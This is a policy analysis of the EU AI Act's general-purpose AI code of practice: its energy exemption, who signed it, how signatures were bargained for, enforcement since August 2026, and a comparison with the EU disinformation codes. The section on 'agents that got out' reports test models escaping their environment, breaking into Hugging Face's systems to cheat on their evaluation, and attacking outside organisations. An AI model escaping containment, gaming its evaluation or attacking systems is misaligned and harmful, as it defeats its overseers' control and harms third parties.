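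On 29 July, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who had followed the Act through Parliament, had called the exemption a major loophole and asked the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment. The Commission approved the code three days later with the exemption still in it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, reported that by the end of October Lagodinsky had complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption violated the Act and made the transparency duty unenforceable.

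The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. It has a reasonable case for not rewriting clauses itself. Article 56 gives it no express power to edit a code, and the authors' independence would mean little if officials could change the text afterwards. Companies were also deciding in those weeks whether to sign, and an amendment would have changed the text they were considering.

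The Commission's case for not assessing individual clauses is much weaker, because nobody can judge whether a code covers a duty without reading the clause on that duty. The Commission could have asked the chairs to correct the exemption, or approved the code on the understanding that signatories must still estimate their energy use. A voluntary code cannot cancel a statutory duty, so a signatory that used the exemption might still breach the Act. But the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and a company that relied on an approved form would have a good excuse.

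All-or-nothing approval also favours anyone who gets a clause into the text late. If the Commission can only accept or reject the whole code, it would have to reject twelve commitments to remove one exemption, which it is very unlikely to do. The energy exemption was a late change, made when most participants had no draft to comment on. It is unclear who asked for it.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry, case 3162/2025/MIK, on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to answer the concerns about energy and explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the code. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

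In April the Commission asked AI developers to contribute to a study on energy consumption, which may also lead to an energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Better measurement methods would make the exemption harder to justify but would not remove it.

Anjinho has since closed the inquiry. She encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 8 October 2026). The Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to change the code, so the next revision is probably the first real chance to remove the exemption.

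### General validity, an option the Commission never used

Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the code through an implementing act, which would have given it "general validity" in the EU. Article 56 allowed this until July 2026 but did not define "general validity", so the effect on a company that had refused to sign depended on which of four readings was right.

| Reading of "general validity" | Effect on a non-signatory |
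|---|---|
| The code binds every provider | It must keep the code's commitments |
| The code is the only accepted way to show compliance | It is not formally bound, but can no longer rely on measures of its own |
| Approval makes the code usable as evidence of compliance | It can still prove compliance in another way |
| The code is valid throughout the EU's territory | Nothing changes |

The Commission's FAQ on the code at first supported the third reading, because it described general validity as what allowed companies to demonstrate compliance by adhering to the code. Eight days after publishing the code, however, the Commission said in guidelines that a positive adequacy assessment was enough for that. General validity therefore either had some further effect or added almost nothing.

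Under the second reading, the phrase has a real effect but the code remains voluntary. Nemitz and Oueslati made a similar proposal in June 2025, urging the Commission to adopt the code even without the companies' signatures and make it the official way of assessing compliance. But Article 53 expressly lets providers that don't follow a code show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. If an implementing act had removed this option, which the legislators had granted, a company could have challenged it in court.

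On either of the first two readings, a company would have gained very little by refusing to sign. But general validity would also have made any concession in the code apply more widely. If the Commission had followed Lagodinsky's suggestion without first correcting the energy clause, it might have extended the exemption to companies that had not signed.

The Council gave its final approval to the Digital Omnibus amendments in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments removed the power from Article 56 when they entered into force in July. Anjinho had asked in February how the Commission would decide whether to use that power, but the Commission no longer had it by the time she closed the inquiry.

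### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies signed at first. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, so at least four of the original companies were no longer on the list. It is unclear whether they withdrew, closed or turned out not to be providers.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
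| Signed Safety and Security only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

The list includes most of the leading Western developers. Apple is not on it, although it was reportedly invited to the provider workshops. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing. A company that isn't listed has not necessarily refused to sign, since it may never have announced a decision.

Few companies were enthusiastic about the code in public. Stieffatre reported in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* that Google and OpenAI were still studying the text the day after its publication. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called the code disproportionate and complained that the copyright section had got worse. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, welcomed better protection of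 trade secrets but wanted more time for companies to comply.

CCIA Europe also said that signatories would remain "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories" unless the code improved. Amazon and Google then signed the same text. They may have thought the association was exaggerating, or that the Commission's goodwill was worth the extra cost. The Commission's guidelines and its promise of leniency towards signatories could also have helped persuade them.

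Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati took this as proof that the code's content had little to do with whether companies signed. They also thought US companies were refusing in order to show support for their government, which opposed European digital rules. The timing fits that explanation, but Meta had already seen two drafts and objected to the second as overreach. According to Stieffatre, Meta was still undecided in July, so its February refusal was apparently not final.

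Meta refused to sign a week later. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty is a little odd, because a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are adequate, and is less sure of the answer. It makes more sense if Meta feared the Commission would hold it to specific promises that the Act does not contain.

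xAI said at the end of July that it supported the safety chapter but considered the rest of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. Article 56 has no rule for a company that adheres only to the safety part of a code, but the Commission accepted xAI's partial signature anyway. Nobody has much reason to challenge this in court, and it gives a company a way to reject a chapter it dislikes without appearing to reject the code.

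### How a threat to refuse can buy concessions

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success". If officials expect the public to judge the code by who signs it, each large company can ask for a weaker clause in return for its signature.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a provider would spend €30 million to keep a draft code's commitments, including the cost of closer scrutiny. Proving compliance another way would cost it €24 million, so it can credibly threaten to refuse to sign. Suppose also that the Commission would give up public protection worth up to €20 million to get the signature.

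The provider offers to sign if the chairs weaken a clause on testing. This change would cut its costs from €30 million to €22 million, but it would cost the public €12 million because other providers would also test less. The Commission will probably want the deal if it can persuade the chairs, since it values the signature at €20 million and would lose only €12 million. The provider would pay €2 million less than if it refused to sign.

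Whether this is a bad deal for the public depends on what the signature achieves. If it makes the company easier to supervise and so prevents €15 million of harm, the public gains a net €3 million. If it prevents only €5 million of harm, and the rest of the Commission's €20 million comes from good publicity and calmer relations with Washington, the public loses a net €7 million. Only the second deal would be capture, but comparing drafts would not show which of the two had occurred.

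A company may also be bluffing. It knows its own costs much better than the Commission does, so it can complain about the burden of signing even if not signing would cost it more. The Commission might then weaken a clause to get a signature it would have received anyway.

There is some evidence that this kind of bargaining took place. In June 2025, while the text could still be changed, the Commission was talking to leading companies to secure their support. Most of the largest providers signed within about three weeks of publication, and would probably have taken longer if the final text had contained something they could not accept. But the chairs kept outside evaluation despite the companies' objections, and Meta refused to sign anyway. The chairs may also have made some concessions on their merits. They can't easily settle the matter because they signed declarations that forbid them to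 disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

### What a credible fallback would change

The threat is weaker if refusing costs the provider more. In the example, suppose the Commission could respond to a refusal by imposing its own rules, which would cost the provider €34 million. The provider then has to estimate how likely the Commission is to do so.

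| Draft | Chance that the Commission imposes its own rules | Cost of signing | Expected cost of refusing | Provider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | €30 million | €24 million | Refuse |
| Weakened | 0% | €22 million | €24 million | Sign |
| Original | 50% | €30 million | €29 million | Refuse |
| Original | 80% | €30 million | €32 million | Sign |

The provider signs the original draft if it thinks the Commission is more than 60% likely to use its fallback. A lower chance still helps the Commission. At 50%, a concession worth just over €1 million would win the signature, compared with just over €6 million if the provider expected no response.

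In 2025 the Commission's fallback of imposing common rules was not very credible. It could impose them if the code was unfinished or inadequate, but a shortage of signatures did not clearly meet either condition, because a complete code could cover every duty even if nobody signed it. Nemitz and Oueslati therefore overstated this when they wrote that the Commission would have to propose alternative rules if large companies did not sign and the Commission did not give the code general validity. It might have been allowed to propose them, but it had no obligation to.

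Refusing to sign also carried little immediate risk. When the code came out, the European Commission said that the AI Office would have to wait one year after the duties began to apply before enforcing them for new models, and two years for existing ones. A company could therefore refuse in July 2025 and see how the law developed before it risked a fine.

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that companies that ignored the code also faced a risk in American courts, where they could appear negligent if their models caused harm and might have to pay punitive damages. A claimant could make this argument, but an American judge does not have to treat a voluntary European code as the standard of reasonable care, and a company could answer that it had taken other precautions. The risk probably changed few companies' decisions about signing.

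The Commission is now in a stronger position. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to examine models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The later date for existing models matters less than it seems, because leading companies replace their models within months. The Commission can no longer give the code general validity, but the effect of doing so was uncertain. Ordinary enforcement is probably the stronger threat, if the Commission is willing to use it against a large company that has not signed.

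### The case for making concessions

Officials who want signatures have a serious reply to all this, which is that the code can protect people only if companies sign it. Outside testing might catch a dangerous model if twenty companies follow a weak clause requiring it, but not if every company ignores a strict one. On this view the chairs were right to give up some of what they wanted.

The reply was strongest in the first year. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties applied but the AI Office could not enforce them, so signatures were the best available way to get specific promises from companies. Signatures also save the AI Office work. If twenty providers each used their own method of assessing systemic risk, its staff would have to judge twenty methods before checking whether the providers followed them.

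But the Commission also measures non-signatories against the code, so the reply overstates what happens without signatures. Even with few signatories, a strict code would give the Commission a demanding standard, which matters more now that it can enforce the duties. If 18 companies would sign a strict text, weakening it to attract two more makes sense only if the public gains more protection from those two than it loses from the other 18.

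For the same reason, the number of signatures is a poor measure of success. One large developer can matter more than ten small ones, and a signature achieves little if the company would have behaved the same way without it. It would be more useful to report how many of the most capable models had outside evaluation, or how many providers documented their energy use. These figures take longer to collect, and companies could dispute them, but they would give officials less reason to drop a clause to get a well-known company to sign.

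### Changing the order of approval

The Commission could publish a draft adequacy assessment before it invites anyone to sign a revised code. It could go through the duties one by one, identify any clause that falls short and give the chairs a few weeks to correct it. Companies would then know what they were signing, and the Commission could deal with an objection like Lagodinsky's without rejecting the whole code. This step would also give companies another chance to lobby, so the Commission should publish every request for a change at this stage.

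The Commission could also prepare common rules while the chairs revise the code, so that companies could see what would happen if the revision failed. This would take staff away from enforcement, and companies might contribute less to the code if they thought the Commission had already decided on its own rules. A short draft covering only the most disputed duties would limit both problems. The Commission would also have to explain when it could lawfully use these rules, because the present wording does not clearly cover a situation where the code is complete and adequate but large providers refuse to sign it.

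## Interpreting, enforcing and revising the code

The code's commitments use terms such as "appropriate", "necessary" and "similarly safe", and someone must later decide whether a signatory's particular test, budget or summary satisfies them. A company that failed to get a clause removed in 2025 can still ask the AI Office to interpret it leniently. It will also meet less opposition than during the drafting, because few people outside the company and the AI Office see its full safety reports.

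Under the code, a provider can do without outside evaluators if it searches for them and finds none. The effect of this rule depends on what the AI Office accepts as a genuine search. For example, a provider might offer evaluators four days of access to a model and find that nobody qualified accepts. If the AI Office treats this as a genuine search, other providers will have little reason to offer more, and outside testing could become rare without any change to the text. If the AI Office asks for a second search on better terms, the rule becomes quite demanding.

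### The signatories' forum

Signatories discuss such questions with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Only signatories can be members, and most have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The Taskforce is meant to promote consistent interpretation and implementation of the code. The European Commission has published the Taskforce's rules of procedure and member list in a document called the Vademecum.

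Authors, independent evaluators and civil society groups therefore have no seat. Neither does Meta, although the Commission also uses the code to assess companies that refused to sign it.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. One subject was the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' safety frameworks, which let a company loosen the limits on its own models if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The argument for these clauses is that holding back achieves little once a dangerous model is already on the market. But if every company has such a clause, one careless release could loosen the limits at all of them.

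The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This restriction counts against the suspicion that the Taskforce exists to relax the code, but "exceptional" and "appropriate" are two more vague terms to interpret. Leading companies release models every few months, so a competitor's risky release may soon not be exceptional.

On copyright, the AI Office went through the measure on web crawlers and said that providers should publish what else they do to identify and respect rights holders' reservations. It also explained that studying how a model is used after release can reveal risks that earlier tests missed, and how. CADE's summary gives the AI Office's position on each subject but doesn't record what the companies asked for, so an outsider can't tell whether the AI Office had changed its position.

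A forum like this is useful because companies can ask about a clause before they risk breaching it, and because an answer given to twenty competitors at once is less likely to favour one of them than an answer given privately. The AI Office could keep both benefits and still publish each interpretation with a short explanation, leaving out anything confidential.

The European Commission already does something similar in its online answers about the Act. One answer, on AI agents, lists the measures in the Safety and Security chapter that relate to a model's autonomy. The Commission calls these views preliminary, which is reasonable for a new technology, and anyone can read them and object.

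Outsiders sit on two other bodies. The Advisory Forum brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, and the Scientific Panel consists of independent experts. At the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from the Portuguese company Starkdata, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The AI Office also reported to the members on its enforcement work.

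However, the Forum advises on the whole Act, and hearing about enforcement is a much weaker form of involvement than discussing a clause with the official who will apply it. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas described a first meeting at which the AI Office set the agenda and ran the proceedings. The elected co-chairs and the new rules of procedure may give members more control.

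### The powers since August 2026

During the first year that the duties applied, the AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, read the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 as promising a "collaborative, staged and proportionate" approach, particularly for providers that approached the AI Office themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the following powers, listed by article of the AI Act in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

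| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and, where necessary, obtain access to it |
| 93 | Order corrective measures, including taking a model off the market |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. A company can also be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information, as Stan noted when the powers took effect.

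Article 93 also allows a settlement. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it orders anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could produce a quick and enforceable remedy, but it could also let a company write its own remedy.

The Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to the code, so officials will often compare a company's conduct with a safety framework the company wrote itself. The company therefore partly chooses the standard officials will judge it by. The AI Office needs to examine whether the framework is good enough as well as whether the company followed it.

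### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the regulator, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He described supervision before August as "very cooperative".

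Commissioner Virkkunen explained the questions to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

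The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions.

Access for evaluators and advice from outsiders are sensible subjects, because the code leaves companies a lot of discretion over both, and a company could comply on paper while learning very little.

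The choice of recipients is harder to judge. Virkkunen said that not every provider had received the safety questions, because the Commission had been in "very close dialogue" with some of them in recent months. She didn't name the companies in either group. Not asking for information the Commission already has makes sense, and it rewards openness. But a formal request creates a legal duty to answer that a conversation doesn't. A company that often talks to officials could also end up under lighter supervision than one with equally good safety practices but fewer staff in Brussels.

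#### The agents that got out

The requests came a few weeks after two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models did this to cheat on their own evaluation, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

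Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarised in October. In November, Uuk passed on a report that the Commission was asking additional questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. The questions also covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

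By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

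The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether it covers them at all. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission argues that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it requires a provider to assess risks that may come from developing a model as well as from using it. It would be odd if that duty began only once a model was on sale. But a court may read an express exemption more broadly than the Commission would like.

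OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the whole code, so the Commission can also check their conduct against the code's security commitments. That doesn't settle the argument, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that the legislators left out, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the law.

### Thirty-six people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to Stan. That is a small number for examining the world's most advanced models, though other parts of the Office work on copyright, legal questions and policy.

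These figures are invented, but they give an idea of the scale. If a thorough evaluation takes six people three months, 36 people can complete 24 a year, provided that nobody works on anything else. If six companies each release five important models a year, the unit could test at most 24 of the 30 and would have to rely on companies' own reports for the rest. One serious incident would reduce the number tested further by taking up people meant for several evaluations.

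In an open letter to EU leaders, signatories including The Future Society, Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests by using its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

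In the European Parliament, Brando Benifei criticised the AI Office for being too passive. According to 高, he complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act. Both accounts could be right if the notification came after the post or if Benifei did not know about it. If OpenAI reported the attack on time, it did what the code asks, but if the regulator found out from the press, there is a problem with its reporting system.

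The Commission responds that enforcement has begun. In October Virkkunen pointed to the requests for information and said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing. It has opened a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models. These could bring in information it would otherwise need staff to find.

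The Commission can fairly defend its speed. It sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers, and if it opens formal investigations in December or January, it will have taken four or five months to do so. That isn't slow for a public authority dealing with a disputed law, but the companies move faster and may have replaced the models in question before the Commission decides anything. The complaint about staff is stronger, and Virkkunen hasn't really answered it in her statements.

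### Who answers for risk inside a company

Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter shows how much a provider can still decide for itself. It concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and it has three measures. Under Measure 8.1, a provider must define and allocate four responsibilities:

- risk oversight, which means supervising the whole arrangement, usually from the board;
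- risk ownership, which means managing the risks that come from one's own work, such as research or product development;
- risk support and monitoring, which means helping the owners and checking on them;
- risk assurance, which means examining whether the arrangement works, as an auditor would.

Measure 8.2 requires that the people who hold these responsibilities have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires the provider to promote a "healthy risk culture".

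On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the code. It uses the ordinary methods of legal interpretation, which consider the wording, the surrounding text and the purpose. It also draws on the EU law principles of proportionality (a rule should not demand more than its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect). It then compares the code's measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends what providers should do first.

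The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and offers a detailed checklist for it. A checklist can show whether a company has assigned someone a responsibility. It is much less useful for the "healthy risk culture" requirement, which seems vaguer at first sight, because it can't easily show whether engineers feel able to object to a launch.

This kind of guidance makes it harder for officials to defer to companies, because an official who accepts a weak arrangement can no longer say that nobody knew what the measure meant. But it appeared more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after enforcement began, by which time companies had already had to design their arrangements. The recommendations also do not bind them.

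At the end of July 2026, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work follows the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The company had a structure of this kind before the code existed. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can review the decision. The committee fits the code's oversight role quite well, the leadership its ownership role, and the advisory group its support and monitoring role.

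An official who accepted this neat match would have learned little about how the advisory group works. The useful questions are whether its members also run the teams whose models they review, who audits the process, and what happened the last time the group advised against a release. The attack on Hugging Face raises the further question of who was responsible for the risk that a model under test could reach the internet.

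The provider also decides most of what Measure 8.2 means in practice. If one developer with 3,000 employees assigned 12 people to monitoring systemic risk and a rival of the same size assigned 60, each could call its resources appropriate. The smaller team might do better work if it had enough computing power and could delay a release. The AI Office has no good basis for telling either company that its team is too small unless it asks both for the same details and compares the answers.

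Some of this discretion is sensible. Companies have different structures, and prescribing an organisation chart would probably produce more paperwork without making them much safer. But the discretion also means that the strictness of the commitment depends on how closely officials question companies about it.

### Revising the text

The Commission's first review of the code is due by mid-2027, and the AI Office can issue guidance in the meantime. No revision appears to be under way yet.

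Article 56 doesn't say who would write a revised code. The 13 chairs took on the first code only, and nothing obliges the AI Office to reappoint them or to use independent authors. It could recruit new chairs, write the changes itself or build on proposals from the Taskforce.

The last option would be convenient, but would give signatories a considerable advantage. By mid-2027 the AI Office will have heard their practical complaints for well over a year, in a forum that nobody else can join. Some of those complaints will be justified, because companies find out which clauses don't work by trying to follow them. Evaluators who got too little access and authors who got no reply to a complaint have practical knowledge too. The AI Office could collect it by publishing a list of the interpretations it has given and asking everyone which ones the new text should keep, change or drop.

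The revision could also conflict with enforcement. It will probably have to address risks during internal testing, and by then the Commission may be investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over those same risks. It would want both companies to sign the new text while it was deciding whether to fine them, and either side might be tempted to link signing to the outcome of the investigations. Separating the officials who negotiate the revision from those who run the investigations would help, although that is difficult with so few technical staff.

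Guidance avoids some of these problems because it can be issued within weeks and needs no new signatures. But a company might object that it adds promises the company never made, and that objection gets stronger the further the guidance departs from the text. Guidance is therefore suited to clarifying terms such as "appropriate resources", while new duties should be added through a revision.

### Telling firm supervision from deference

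An outsider cannot read the safety reports or sit in on the Taskforce, but some signs would be visible.

| What to look for | Suggests firm supervision | Suggests deference |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations from the Taskforce | Published with reasons, including those that companies disliked | Known only to members |
| Formal requests | Sent also to companies in close contact with the Commission | Sent mainly to companies that ignore its emails |
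| A poor or late answer | A second request with a deadline, then a fine | More informal talks with no end date |
| Testing | The AI Office tests some models itself | It relies on the provider's results |
| Exemptions from outside evaluation | It rejects some and publishes how many | Every claim succeeds |
| Settlements | Specific, binding commitments that someone checks | General promises to improve |

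Fines are not a very reliable sign of effective enforcement. A regulator can succeed without them by persuading a company to delay a dangerous release, and a large fine for a missing form may do nothing for safety. A lack of fines is worrying mainly when companies' behaviour has not changed either. Outsiders can observe some of these changes, for example if independent evaluators report getting more time with a model than they did a year earlier.

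The decision on OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first good opportunity to apply these tests. If the Commission opens formal investigations, their scope will matter as much as the decision to open them, because an investigation limited to late paperwork would not address the models' escape. If it decides not to open them, it may have concluded that the research exemption applies, that the companies have fixed the problem, or that a dispute with two large American firms is not worth the trouble. People outside the Commission could tell which only if it published its reasons.

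## Comparison with EU codes for online platforms and AI-generated content

Before work on the general-purpose AI code began, large online platforms had agreed to voluntary EU codes on hate speech in 2016 and disinformation in 2018. Since 2025 both have had a formal role under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In 2026 the AI Office published a second code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Outsiders have had time to check whether companies kept their promises under the two older codes, and comparing the newer one with the general-purpose AI code shows what the AI Office changed.

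| | General-purpose AI (2025) | Disinformation (2018) | Disinformation (2022 version) | Hate speech (2016, revised 2025) | AI-generated content (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | 13 independent experts | Platforms and advertisers | Signatories, including fact-checkers and civil society groups | The Commission and four companies, in 2016 | Six independent experts |
| Law behind it | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | None specific to disinformation | Digital Services Act, formally since July 2025 | National hate speech laws; Digital Services Act since 2025 | AI Act, Article 50 |
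| Can commitments be measured? | Partly; there are some deadlines but many vague terms | Hardly; there are no common indicators | Largely; companies must report specified data | Yes, by response times and removal rates | Partly; outsiders can look for marks and labels |
| Who checks | The Commission | The companies themselves, then the Commission | The Commission, and outside auditors since 2025 | Civil society groups, and outside auditors since 2025 | Mostly national authorities |
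| If a company leaves | It must prove compliance another way | Bad publicity | It must show that its other measures deal with the risks | At first bad publicity, now as for disinformation | It must prove compliance another way |

### The disinformation code of 2018

In 2018 the Commission set up a forum on disinformation with two groups. The Working Group, made up of online platforms, advertisers and their trade associations, wrote the code. The Sounding Board, made up of media organisations, civil society groups, fact-checkers and academics, could comment on drafts and give a final opinion but could not change the text.

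The two groups fell out on 17 September, nine days before publication. According to the European Commission's minutes, *Fourth meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (2018), officials suggested adding indicators of whether the code was effective, not only whether companies had carried it out. The Sounding Board's spokesperson, the academic Ravi Kiran Vatrapu, said the Board could not support the draft, which had vague commitments, no quantifiable indicators and no way to ensure compliance. Representatives of commercial television, public broadcasters, radio stations and journalists then left the meeting.

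A week later the Sounding Board (2018) gave its unanimous opinion that the text was "by no means self-regulation". The Board found that the text included no way to monitor or enforce the commitments, and concluded that the platforms had not delivered a code of practice.

The companies published it anyway. The final version was very similar to the July draft and seemed to satisfy the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation adopted by multiparty forum despite divisions*. The Working Group had made some changes, such as a clearer promise to disclose who paid for political advertisements and how much. But it did not have to accept the indicators, and the Commission had no disinformation law it could use to press for them.

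The 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation had 15 commitments on advertising, political advertising, fake accounts, help for users and access for researchers. Each company chose which to accept. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later.

The *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), by European Commission staff, reviews the code's first year, drawing on the companies' own reports, a study by the consultancy VVA and monitoring by ERGA, a group of national media regulators. It credits the code with progress on political advertising. Before the 2019 European elections, the main platforms labelled political advertisements in the EU for the first time and put them in searchable public libraries. Facebook ran about 444,000 such advertisements between March and September 2019, for which advertisers paid about €31.5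 million.

Most of the review was about shortcomings, and several were the ones the Sounding Board had identified before the code started:

- Companies had promised to work out a definition of "issue-based advertising", which covers subjects such as health or the environment, but only Facebook did so.
- There were no common indicators, so nobody could compare platforms. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in three months, but this was a total that gave regulators no way to judge the effect in their own countries.
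- The signatories had promised to appoint an outside organisation to review their reports and never managed to find one.
- The only penalty was expulsion, which depended on companies being willing to expel a competitor.

The Commission therefore took two years to confirm much of what its advisers had told it in September 2018. It could have learned this sooner if the Working Group had needed the Board's agreement. But with a veto in place, the platforms could have withdrawn, and the Commission had no law to fall back on.

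### The 2022 rewrite and Twitter's exit

The signatories rewrote the code in 2022, after the Commission called for stronger commitments. According to *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), the new version had 44 commitments divided into 128 measures, and 44 signatories by July 2024. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* counted 40 signatories in January 2025. Fact-checkers and civil society groups could also sign the new version, and Democracy Reporting International, which campaigns for democratic participation, did so in 2023.

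The rewrite addressed the complaint about measurement. Under one commitment, for example, platforms had to help set up and fund an independent body that would decide which researchers could see their data. They also had to disclose how much they had paid and how many research projects had received access. The largest platforms reported every six months using a common template, which media regulators had developed in consultation with the signatories.

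Mündges and Park led a team that examined the first reports, 859 pages from early 2023. Two people independently graded each measure from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and the lead authors settled disagreements.

| Company | Average grade | Measures with missing explanations | Measures with missing figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 44% | 53% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 52% | 65% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 43% | 50% |
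| Microsoft | 1.9 | 54% | 59% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Some answers were irrelevant. In response to a question in the template about tools for media literacy, Instagram described a campaign to teach young people about its privacy settings and screen-time controls.

The grades are for reporting, so they don't directly show how well a company dealt with disinformation. But the companies had also committed to reporting and had seen the questions in advance, so those that gave half-empty answers failed to keep the code, even if they did good work against disinformation.

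Twitter left the code in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk. Many sections of its report had already been blank, and other passages seemed to come straight from its website, so leaving changed less than the publicity suggested. The code had no penalty for filing an incomplete report or for leaving. An official list of signatories would still have included Twitter for months after it had apparently stopped trying to comply.

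### Fewer promises once auditors were coming

The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, endorsed the code under the Digital Services Act in February 2025, according to the newspaper Eesti Elu. The change took effect on 1 July. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and following a recognised code is one way to do this. Independent auditors must check every year whether platforms are meeting their commitments. If they find a problem, the platform has a month to deal with their recommendations.

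Platforms may still refuse to join the recognised code or accept only some of its commitments, but refusing without a good explanation can count against them when the Commission considers whether they have broken the Act. Democracy Reporting International's description of the code as "legally binding" is therefore too strong.

In January 2025, just before the endorsement, the platforms told the Commission which measures they would accept from then on. On average they accepted 31% fewer than in 2022.

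| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
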